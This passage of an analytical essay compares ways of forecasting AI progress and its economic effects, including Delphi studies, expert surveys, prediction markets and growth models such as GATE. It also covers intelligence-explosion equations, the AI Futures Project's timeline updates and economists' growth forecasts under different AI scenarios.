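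For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Before the later rounds, the researchers sent everyone the experts' anonymous reasons and histograms of their answers. They also pre-filled the form with each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

Assuming organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. "Catastrophe" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy, which is a far lower bar than human extinction. One disaster could fall into several risk categories, so the percentages can't be added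 together. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments gave chances of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for disasters with at least 800 million deaths, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

The researchers counted ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly on it. For vulnerability, 81% of the combinations with a median of "extremely vulnerable" met this test, but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable" did. In the severity ratings, experts still differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was. Saeri and colleagues write that the method "exposes rather than resolves" these disagreements.

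A Delphi study mostly corrects misunderstandings and makes participants aware of each other's arguments. Nobody scored these experts for accuracy, and some volunteered through a public form. The researchers acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than their colleagues and less well calibrated than practised forecasters. For these reasons, the percentages are closer to ESPAI's educated guesses than to LEAP's scored forecasts.

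### Questions that settle late or never

Forecasts can be scored only once the outcome is known. A panellist who forecasts AGI for 2050 won't get a score for decades, and by then neither the prize nor the feedback will be much use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that panellists in wave 9 estimated the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. A prize gives them little reason to avoid guessing too low, because they are unlikely to care about losing it if the catastrophe happens. In wave 10, described in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, they forecast benefits such as longer lives under different speeds of AI progress. If progress is slow, nobody can check their forecasts for fast progress.

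One remedy is to score people on short-term questions and trust the most accurate forecasters on long-term ones. This assumes that skill at short-term forecasting carries over to the long term, and so far there is little evidence that it does.

Reciprocal scoring, which the tournament used for its long-run questions, rewards a forecaster for predicting what another group of forecasters will say. If she expects that group to work hard and judge well, her best guess about its answer should be close to her best guess about the truth. Forecasters can be scored immediately, but the method can't reveal an error that everyone shares. If both groups expect slow progress, both will score well even if progress turns out to be fast.

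The organisers can also have a later panel judge the outcome. In the first wave of LEAP, panellists read three scenarios for the end of 2030. AI is a useful assistant in the slow scenario, an effective collaborator in the moderate one, and able to outdo the best human minds and workers in the rapid one. Panellists then estimated what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's estimate for the rapid scenario was 23%.

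The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that the rapid scenario only had to be the closest of three, and that the panellists hadn't given probabilities at all. They had estimated a share of votes. If $P$ is the chance of rapid progress, $s_1$ is the share of panellists who would vote for it if it came, and $s_0$ is the share who would do so anyway, the expected share is

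$$P\,s_1+(1-P)\,s_0$$

Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects it to get 75% of the votes if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, should predict a vote share of 23%. Someone who gives it only a 5% chance, but expects shares of 80% and 20%, should also predict 23%, even though they think rapid progress is a quarter as likely.

The institute corrected the wording to state that the average expert predicted 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario. But the scenario descriptions were long, and one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question as asking for a probability. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so the 23% may mix predictions of what panellists would choose with estimates of how likely the scenario is.

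The institute's researchers chose the awkward design because they wanted a question they could score, and people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true. Asking about the panel's verdict also separates a stubborn person's own opinion from what she expects her colleagues to conclude. The researchers added that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which seems fair, since this was one question among 18. Still, many readers will care most about how fast AI will progress overall, so a plain probability would have been worth collecting alongside the estimate of votes, even if nobody could score it.

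The choice of scenarios creates another difficulty. Anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes still had to treat it as the nearest match, although it includes robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes. Other parts of the scenario already understate progress. AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems in it, which is no longer true of mathematics. A panel voting in 2030 will have to decide how to weigh rapid progress in one field against slow progress in another.

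### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, participants trade contracts on events instead of being scored by an organiser. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents can be read as a chance of about 30%. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, October 2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Overall, the forecasts matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

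The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, calls 2026 the year prediction markets turned from an obscure hobby into a multi-billion dollar industry. But they suit short-term questions best. If savings earn 4% a year, even a contract certain to pay $1 in 24 years is worth only 39 cents today, unless the market pays interest. A price of 39 cents for AGI by 2050 could therefore mean near certainty. No one would buy a contract on human extinction in the hope of collecting, either. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, also complains that markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest. Market prices also don't show who holds which view, or why.

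### When a large survey is still the better choice

| | People | Contact with other participants | Repeated with the same people | Scored for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,778 researchers | none | no | no |
| LEAP | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the public | can compare their forecasts with published results | yes, for at least three years | yes |
| 2022 tournament | 169 | teamwork | yes, for four months | yes |
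| Delphi study | 272 experts | anonymous reasons and answers | yes, three rounds | no |

A large survey is better than a small panel or tournament for finding out how common a belief is. If 10% of respondents give a certain answer, the 95% margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points with the 1,321 people who answered ESPAI's broad question about extinction, and nearly 7 points with the 76 computer scientists in LEAP's first waves. The nine AI specialists in the tournament would be almost no use for this.

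ESPAI's researchers also invite recent authors of every rank, not only prominent people or volunteers. The survey's 15% response rate leaves room for bias, but LEAP takes far more of participants' time and recruited a smaller share of the experts on its lists. LEAP's selection is an advantage for a government that wants to know what the most influential specialists think, but not for one that wants to know what the field as a whole thinks.

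ESPAI has used nearly identical questions since 2016, so researchers can compare answers from before and after the release of ChatGPT. LEAP began only in 2025 and has repeated few questions so far. It should eventually produce better evidence than ESPAI about how views change because it follows the same individuals, provided that they stay. The number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third.

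A survey is also cheaper. Paying LEAP's 339 experts $2,000 each for a full year would come to $678,000, before prizes, staff and the other two groups. ESPAI's 2023 round paid respondents at most about $139,000. The saving matters less to someone who only wants a forecast, because specialised AI systems can now produce one. Alexander reports that they equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, which would take a team of superforecasters weeks and thousands of dollars. It is still unclear how well the AI systems do on less traditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another.

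## Economic models and the expert guesses inside them

A researcher who predicts in the ESPAI survey that machines will probably outperform people at everything by 2047 doesn't have to say how fast chips will improve before then, or how much companies will spend on them. An economist who builds a model has to choose a number for each, and readers can change those numbers to see how much they affect the result.

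A model's results also agree with each other. ESPAI's respondents put full automation of labour 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, although the two sound nearly the same. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, rules out this kind of inconsistency because its growth model uses a single curve for the share of tasks that AI can do at each level of computing power. If the curve is wrong, all the results will be wrong, though still consistent.

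Some of a model's inputs come from measurements, but others come from the same sort of people who answer surveys.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

The economist Daron Acemoglu produced one of the best-known low estimates of AI's economic effects. In a paper that first appeared in 2024, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treats AI as a way of doing existing tasks more cheaply. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which links small savings in one part of the economy to productivity as a whole:

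$$\text{productivity gain}\approx\text{share of the economy's tasks affected}\times\text{average cost saving}$$

Productivity here means total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu's figures for the next ten years are roughly these:

1. AI could help with tasks that make up 19.9% of the economy.
2. Companies will find it worth using for 23% of those tasks, which is 4.6% of the economy.
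3. AI cuts the labour cost of these tasks by 27%. Labour is only a little over half of their total cost, so the total cost falls by 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

If companies used AI for every task it could help with, the 23% would become 100% and the gain would rise to 2.9%, which is still under 0.3% a year. Even if AI could help with every task in the economy, the gain would be at most 14.4%, the saving on each task. No choice of the first two numbers produces explosive growth, so the conclusion that AI will have a modest effect is partly built into the calculation's assumptions.

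*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects to this assumption. It accepts that the formula is simple but argues that Acemoglu leaves out the most important channels, such as AI getting better at tasks that machines already do, creating new tasks, or speeding up research. If more fields came to rely on computing for their research, that alone could double the rate of productivity growth, according to the essay.

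The inputs come from very different sources. The 27% is an average from two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support, in which researchers measured how much faster people worked with AI. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, so Acemoglu has to assume that it also holds for language models. The 19.9% is based on 2023 work by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They had human annotators and GPT-4 read descriptions of thousands of work tasks and judge whether a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality.

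The annotators and GPT-4 neither did the tasks nor watched anyone do them, so their answers are educated guesses, much like those in ESPAI. The answers also reflect expectations from early 2023, before AI could complete software projects that take an expert two working days. If the share of exposed tasks were 50% instead of 19.9%, the ten-year gain would be about 1.7%.

These questions are still better than ESPAI's most general ones, because an annotator can form a sensible opinion about whether AI could halve the time it takes to summarise a contract, and someone else can soon test that opinion.

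### How growth could feed on itself

Acemoglu's calculation runs in one direction, from AI to output. In a growth model like GATE, output also affects AI:

1. Society invests in chips and in research on better hardware and software.
2. The investment increases "effective compute", the amount of computation available after allowing for more efficient software.
3. With more effective compute, developers can train AI to do a larger share of tasks, and can run more copies of it, which GATE counts as "digital workers".
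4. Output rises, and society invests part of the increase in more chips and research.

In GATE's default settings, the human labour force grows by 0.25% a year. But digital workers can multiply as fast as society can build chips and improve software. According to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), this drives explosive growth in a range of standard models. "Explosive" here means that the world economy grows by more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate.

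What holds growth back is the work that AI still can't do. If AI designs a thousand new drugs a day but people have to run every clinical trial, patients won't get a thousand new drugs a day. Economists describe how tightly one task limits another with a substitution parameter, $\rho$. GATE combines the work done on all tasks into one total:

$$T=\left(\int_0^1 T_i^{\,\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

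Here $T_i$ is the amount of work done on task $i$, whether by people or machines. If $\rho$ is far below zero, a shortage of one kind of work is hard to make up with more of another. Suppose that machines do an unlimited amount of work on a share $f$ of the tasks, and people do the same amount as before on the rest. The first group of tasks then drops out of the sum, and the total grows by a factor of

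$$(1-f)^{1/\rho}$$

With $\rho=-0.5$ and a third of tasks automated, this is 2.25, which is also the example in GATE's documentation. Other values give very different answers:

| Share of tasks with unlimited machine labour | $\rho=-5$ | $\rho=-0.65$ (GATE's default) | $\rho=-0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.08 times | 1.9 times | 7.6 times |
| 90% | 1.6 times | 35 times | 100,000 times |
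| 99% | 2.5 times | 1,200 times | 10 billion times |

The three columns cover the range that GATE lets users choose. In the left column, almost nothing happens until machines can do the very last tasks, while in the right column the economy is transformed long before that. At first, actual output would rise by less than the table shows, because it also depends on capital such as buildings and equipment. It would rise by more if workers moved to the tasks that machines can't do. GATE doesn't allow values of $\rho$ of zero or higher, at which unlimited work on a single group of tasks would be enough for unlimited output.

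The default of −0.65 is roughly the midpoint of a range of estimates for the whole economy. Those estimates come from decades in which no machine could do most office work, so applying them to AI takes some judgement. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub praises GATE but considers the fixed $\rho$ a significant limitation. An AI system that starts as an assistant to experienced workers may later replace or supervise them, so the parameter could change during the period the model covers. He suspects that many of the results would be fragile if it did.

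### What GATE's results are worth

In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth of more than 30% a year requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks. The run also projects 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. AI had made little visible difference to GDP by late 2026, which supports their view. By comparison, the median economist in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expects US growth of only 3.5% a year even if AI progresses rapidly.

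Epoch AI's researchers found these results implausibly aggressive, so they added three optional assumptions that slow growth. The first is that companies keep only part of the benefit from their research and therefore do less of it. The second is that investors are unsure whether AI will ever be able to do more than 30% of tasks, and the third is that workers can't move to a new task when AI takes over their old one. With all three included, the modeled economy still grows 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew in their best years.

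The brakes show that faster growth doesn't depend on one generous assumption. But the modellers also added them because they had an opinion about what a plausible answer would look like. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that adding bottlenecks could amount to forcing a particular result, and say this is partly why they left them off by default.

The amount of investment is easier to check. GATE calculates that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output. Major AI companies spent less than a hundredth of that in 2024, about $200 billion, according to an estimate in GATE's appendix. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* lists the investment figure among the model's unrealistic predictions. Two of the brakes together reduce that figure only to about 15% of world output.

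This is arguably not a failed forecast, because GATE calculates what a benevolent planner with full knowledge of the economy would do, and real companies are neither benevolent nor fully informed. World wages are about $50 trillion a year, so spending half of that once to automate most work sooner could be worthwhile. Potlogea and Ho take the result as some evidence that the world is investing too little. But they admit that they can't say exactly why the gap is so large, and the model's growth depends on that investment. If nobody spends $25 trillion because of something that investors can see and the model omits, the same thing would probably slow growth as well.

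Critics disagree about whether GATE is too aggressive or too conservative. It treats software as a perfect substitute for people at every task, although physical work such as plumbing would also require robots. It also leaves out market power and the time companies take to adopt new technology. But this version of GATE holds the rest of technology constant and assumes that AI does no research, so it may be too conservative. Potlogea and Ho find it reassuring to have critics on both sides, but the errors in each direction may not be the same size.

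Epoch AI tells users to read GATE's outputs as conditional forecasts, meaning that they describe what would happen if the inputs were right.

### The inputs that nobody has measured

One input to GATE is the amount of effective compute it would take to train AI that can do every task, which nobody knows. The default is $10^{36.5}$ operations, more than 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of 2025. It comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated it using "biological anchors", such as how much computation the human brain performs and how much evolution took to produce the brain.

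Users can choose any value from $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$, a range of eight tenfold increases. GATE's appendix puts the current trend at about five tenfold increases in compute per decade. At that pace, moving from the lowest value to the highest would delay full automation by 16 years.

Other inputs are no more certain. GATE's appendix calls the maximum possible efficiency of AI software "highly speculative", and gives it as $10^4$ times today's level in a table and $10^5$ in the text. The modellers chose a round number based on several rough arguments, including one about how efficiently people learn. An expert answering ESPAI might reason in much the same way.

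Writing such guesses down lets people check them later, as happened with Cotra's own model. According to a retrospective that a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the model was close on how much companies would be willing to spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. But it assumed software efficiency would improve by 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%. The 30% estimate came mainly from one paper about one image-recognition task. Over five years, software becomes 3.7 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%.

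The model missed badly, but the miss is useful because a reader can replace the part that failed and keep the parts that worked. If a survey's date turns out to be too late, nobody can tell which part of the respondents' thinking was wrong.

### The newest growth models

The models of 2026 differ mostly in how soon bottlenecks disappear. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a chain of "weak links", in which slow human work limits what fast machines can add. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so in a model like this even unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

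*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a critique from March, cites Jones and Tonetti's estimate that AI would make output 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, machines improve at everything as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak, expects at least 30% a year by then in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), mostly because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. The disagreement is largely between two expert guesses about when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks, which is also what ESPAI respondents are asked to estimate.

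Another group of models lets AI do the research that improves AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from a standard equation for how research produces ideas and replaces the human researchers with AI. The number of AI researchers that a company can run is its compute $C$ multiplied by how efficiently its AI uses compute, $A$. Efficiency then improves at a rate of

$$\dot{A}=\delta\,C^{\lambda}A^{\,1+\lambda-\beta}$$

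where $\delta$ is a constant. More efficient AI means more researchers, and $\lambda$ measures how much they add, allowing for the fact that they sometimes duplicate each other's work. The easiest improvements come first, and $\beta$ measures how much harder the later ones are. If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, progress keeps accelerating even on a fixed number of chips, and the equation reaches infinity on a definite date, which people call a singularity. If $\lambda$ is smaller, progress slows down.

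GATE's appendix contains estimates of both numbers, 0.4 and 0.32, although GATE doesn't use them in this way. With these values, the exponent on $A$ is 1.08. If AI took over all the research while efficiency was growing at 70% a year, GATE's starting rate, efficiency in the equation would reach infinity in about 18 years. If $\lambda$ were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the exponent would be 0.98 and there would be no explosion. Growth would slow to about 56% a year over the same 18 years.

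The figure of 0.4 comes from Stockfish, a chess program for which researchers had by far the best data. Chess programs may be a fair guide to AI research, but deciding whether they are takes expert judgement, and a small error here changes the answer completely.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) states that progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the supply of automated research. It adds that making AI more capable isn't enough, because without efficiency gains a company could run only a fixed number of AI researchers. If people have to do some essential part of the research, progress eventually slows to their speed.

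Chips could also be the bottleneck, since AI researchers need them for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to measure this with data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of the model, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In another, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they can't at all. The researchers' choice of equation therefore determines whether the same data support an intelligence explosion or rule one out.

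Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model AI research and the wider economy together. Better AI speeds up research in several fields, and the extra output pays for more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this in their model if automation advances fast enough, but the speed of automation is again an input. In a review by the economists Trammell and Korinek, automating production so that machines can build more machines raises growth dramatically under almost any assumptions, while automating research alone may not.

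### A forecast built on a trend

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes a model that forecasts when particular kinds of AI will arrive. Its main early milestone is the automated coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model put this milestone three to five years later than the group's previous one, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

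The first version relied on METR's time horizon. The modellers chose the length of task that an automated coder would have to complete 80% of the time, estimated how quickly the horizon was doubling, and calculated when it would reach that length. METR measures the horizon, but nobody has measured what horizon an automated coder needs.

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his 50% date for the automated coder from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons. METR had published a new version of its measurements, newer models had kept to the fast trend, and Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He had also cut the required horizon from three years to one "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", a new model from Anthropic.

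Going from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings ($\log_2 3$). At four months each, that is a little over six months, or roughly a third of the change in his forecast. The faster doubling time probably mattered more. Starting from a horizon of one hour, it takes 11 doublings to reach a year of work (about 2,000 hours), and these take 60 months at the old pace and 44 at the new one. (The two effects add up to more than the published change, but the full model doesn't assume a steady pace.)

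Kokotajlo's impression of Opus 4.6 affected the forecast without determining it, and the same model was already in the data. This could be reasonable. If Opus 4.6 was more useful for real work than its time horizon suggested, an automated coder might not need such a long horizon. It could also mean that Opus 4.6 influenced the forecast twice. The formula can't be used to tell which is true, because the judgement is made before the formula is applied.

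By August, the modellers had themselves concluded that the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" for this purpose, and weren't sure that any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, add two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "uplift", meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. A simple version of the uplift method fits in one line. If the uplift is now $U_0$, an automated coder would give $U_1$, and $U-1$ doubles every $d$ months, the waiting time is

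$$d\times\log_2\frac{U_1-1}{U_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median inputs are a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. These give 4.25 doublings over 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

These numbers are based partly on a survey in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift, with an average of 4. METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study, but thought this too low because people who expected to benefit from AI were less likely to take part. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher outside the group, had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research as a whole. Kokotajlo settled on 2. The employees' answers suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, but he chose five, partly out of deference to colleagues whose "subjective sense" was that it was longer.

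The automated coder arrives in September 2027 if the starting point is the employees' figure of 4, in May 2029 if it is METR's 1.2, and in spring 2030 if it is 1.04. The formula and the other two inputs are the same in all three cases.

The three authors used the full model with their own inputs, gave the three methods their own weights, and then adjusted the results by hand. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes that nobody had noticed. Halstead thought that the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident, and lowered it to 60%. Their final forecasts in August were as follows:

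| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people who built the same model together disagree by two years about the 50% date and by forty years about the 90% date. One might expect about as much disagreement from three survey respondents.

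Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same answer, and this made him somewhat more confident. He says that he chose the inputs without doing the calculation in his head, which is some reassurance. But a person who expects an automated coder in about 2028 may unknowingly choose inputs that produce that date. In a footnote to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the modellers acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland looked at some of the results before he set his inputs. The methods' agreement would be much better evidence if different people had supplied the inputs for each.

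The next surprise came within three months. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

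They responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In these, there was a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. This milestone is more demanding than the automated coder because it requires AI that a company would rather have than a team of the best human researchers. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

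METR's estimate pointed towards earlier dates, but February 2027 is less certain than it looks. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, which reproduces the 1.7, its contribution could be anywhere from a factor of 1.2 to 2.4. The authors also couldn't reach a firm conclusion about why their model had been wrong. The few simulated futures that survived may have matched METR's number for reasons unrelated to what happened at Anthropic.

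### When a guess is better inside a model

Splitting a question into parts makes the answer more accurate only if people know the parts much better than the whole. Suppose each of Acemoglu's three inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent. The errors would partly cancel, but the product could still easily be wrong by a factor of about 3.3 ($2^{\sqrt{3}}$), which would put the gain anywhere from 0.2% to 2.2%. An economist who could guess the total to within a factor of two would do better to use that guess instead.

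A chip engineer may know a lot about how much computing a dollar will buy in 2030 and nothing about clinical trials. An economic model can use her estimate of the first without her opinion on the second, whereas her answer to ESPAI would be a single date that depends on both.

A model is also an improvement when its inputs can be checked before its output can. Researchers could check Cotra's figure for software progress within a few years, and METR's estimate contradicted the AI Futures Model in less than three months.

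The gain is smallest when a model's result depends on one input that nobody has measured. If a model of AI research predicts explosive progress when that input is 0.4 but progress that fizzles out when it is 0.3, its forecast mainly reflects its author's opinion of that number. GATE's date for full automation also depends on a guess about biological anchors. Averaging such a date with a survey of AI researchers may count some of the same opinions twice.

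GATE is more useful for questions that don't need a date, such as whether growth would speed up long before AI could do everything. In the model it does, even with all three brakes switched on. Someone who disagrees has to name a bottleneck that the model leaves out or argue for a much lower $\rho$. Golub similarly values the model for giving economists "a starting point to argue about".

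## Separating forecasts of AI progress from forecasts of its economic effects

A forecast of how fast the economy will grow once AI is much better combines a guess about how good AI will get with a guess about what that will do to the economy. AI researchers know more about the first and economists know more about the second. If a survey asks either group only for a growth rate, everyone who answers has to guess at something outside their field. When two answers differ, readers can't tell whether the respondents disagree about AI progress or about its economic effects.

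Another option is to split the question. AI researchers estimate the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress, economists estimate what growth would follow in each case, and whoever needs the forecast combines the estimates.

### Putting the two halves together

Suppose that exactly one of the scenarios $S_1,\dots,S_n$ will happen. The law of total probability then gives the chance of any event $E$, such as growth above 5%:

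$$P(E)=\sum_i P(S_i)\,P(E\mid S_i)$$

The same weighting gives average growth, if $g_i$ is the growth expected in scenario $i$:

$$\bar g=\sum_i P(S_i)\,g_i$$

Here is an invented example:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, from AI researchers | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Yearly growth, from economists | 2% | 3% | 8% |

The combined forecast is $0.4\times2+0.4\times3+0.2\times8=3.6$, or growth of 3.6% a year.

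Now suppose that the AI researchers see an impressive new model and move 20 points of probability from slow to rapid. The economists haven't changed their minds, but the forecast rises to 4.8%. It would also rise to 4.8% if the AI researchers kept their original probabilities and the economists decided that rapid progress would bring 14% growth instead of 8%. If the economists decided on 4%, the forecast would fall to 2.8%.

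How much the forecast of AI progress affects expected growth depends on the forecast of its economic effects, and vice versa. Moving ten points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one adds 0.6 points to expected growth here, because growth in the two scenarios differs by six points. If the economists expected 3% growth in the rapid scenario, only one point more than in the slow one, the same move would add just 0.1 points, and the AI researchers' views would hardly affect the result.

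### What economists expect at each pace

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked every participant to forecast AI progress and its economic effects separately. A reader can therefore combine one group's probabilities for AI progress with another group's growth forecasts.

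The final sample has 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Most of the economists work on growth and technology (43) or on AI (24). The researchers also invited Nobel laureates and other famous economists, but only two of them are in the sample. The survey took eight hours on average, compared with 15 minutes for ESPAI. Experts earned $100 an hour, but only about 3% of the 4,866 contacted finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited. Giving more weight to under-represented groups of economists made little difference to the results.

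Participants read three scenarios for the end of 2030, much like the ones LEAP uses:

- In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

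The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person. They don't specify how many companies use it, so participants had to forecast adoption themselves.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%. The AI experts (the company and policy people together) put 62% on moderate or rapid progress, almost the same as the economists' 61%.

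The economic forecasts below are medians. Growth is the yearly average over the five years before each date. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| | Growth to 2030, overall | if rapid | Growth to 2050, overall | if rapid | Participation in 2050, overall | if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
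| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Every group expects AI to improve a lot by 2030 and the economy to grow at close to its recent rate of 2.4%. The groups differ most over the long-run effects of rapid progress. If AI does progress rapidly, the AI experts expect growth nearly two points higher than the economists do, and they expect 8% unemployment in 2050, compared with the economists' 6%.

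Growth of 3.5% would still be a large change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, US growth last exceeded that rate over a whole decade between 1992 and 2001. Growing at 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the economy 25% larger by 2050. The fall in participation is also large. Economists expect participation in 2050 to be 59.2% if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid. The 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people at today's population, which the researchers round to 10 million lost jobs. They warn that this difference isn't strictly the effect of AI, because a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too.

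Economists were also very unsure about the rapid scenario. The median economist's 80% range for growth in 2050 runs from 1% to 7%. When the researchers pooled all the economists' answers for that scenario, the chance of participation below 45% was about one in seven.

The economists' forecasts for each AI scenario are consistent with their overall forecast. Weighting their median growth forecasts for 2030 (2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%) by the average probabilities they gave the scenarios gives 2.5%, the same as their median overall forecast. Changing only the probabilities has little effect on the growth forecast. Someone who is certain of rapid progress but accepts the economists' growth figures would forecast 3.3% instead of 2.5%. When LEAP put a shorter version of the questions to its own panel in February 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, twice the median in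 the main study, but the median growth forecast was still 2.5%.

So much depends on whether the economists are right about growth in the rapid scenario. Their most common argument was that companies take decades to get much out of a new general technology, as they did with electricity and personal computers. Their forecasts of AI use fit this argument. Even if progress is rapid, the median economist expects workers to use generative AI in only 24% of their working hours in 2030. Other economists mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

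This is a good reason to expect modest growth in 2030, but a weaker one for 2050. By then, AI will have been better than people at most tasks for twenty years, and the same economists expect it to assist with 62% of work hours. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that showing participants charts of past growth while they answered may have tied their forecasts too closely to history. But forecasts of explosive growth from computers or the internet would have been badly wrong.

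### What the experts disagree about

Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about the economics but disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger's team concluded the opposite, that forecasters disagree mainly about the economics.

Suppose that two forecasters, Ana and Ben, expect average growth of 2.9% and 2.3%. Either of these would produce that result:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall |
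|---|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree about AI | Ana 30%, Ben 10% | both 5% | both 2% | 2.9% and 2.3% |
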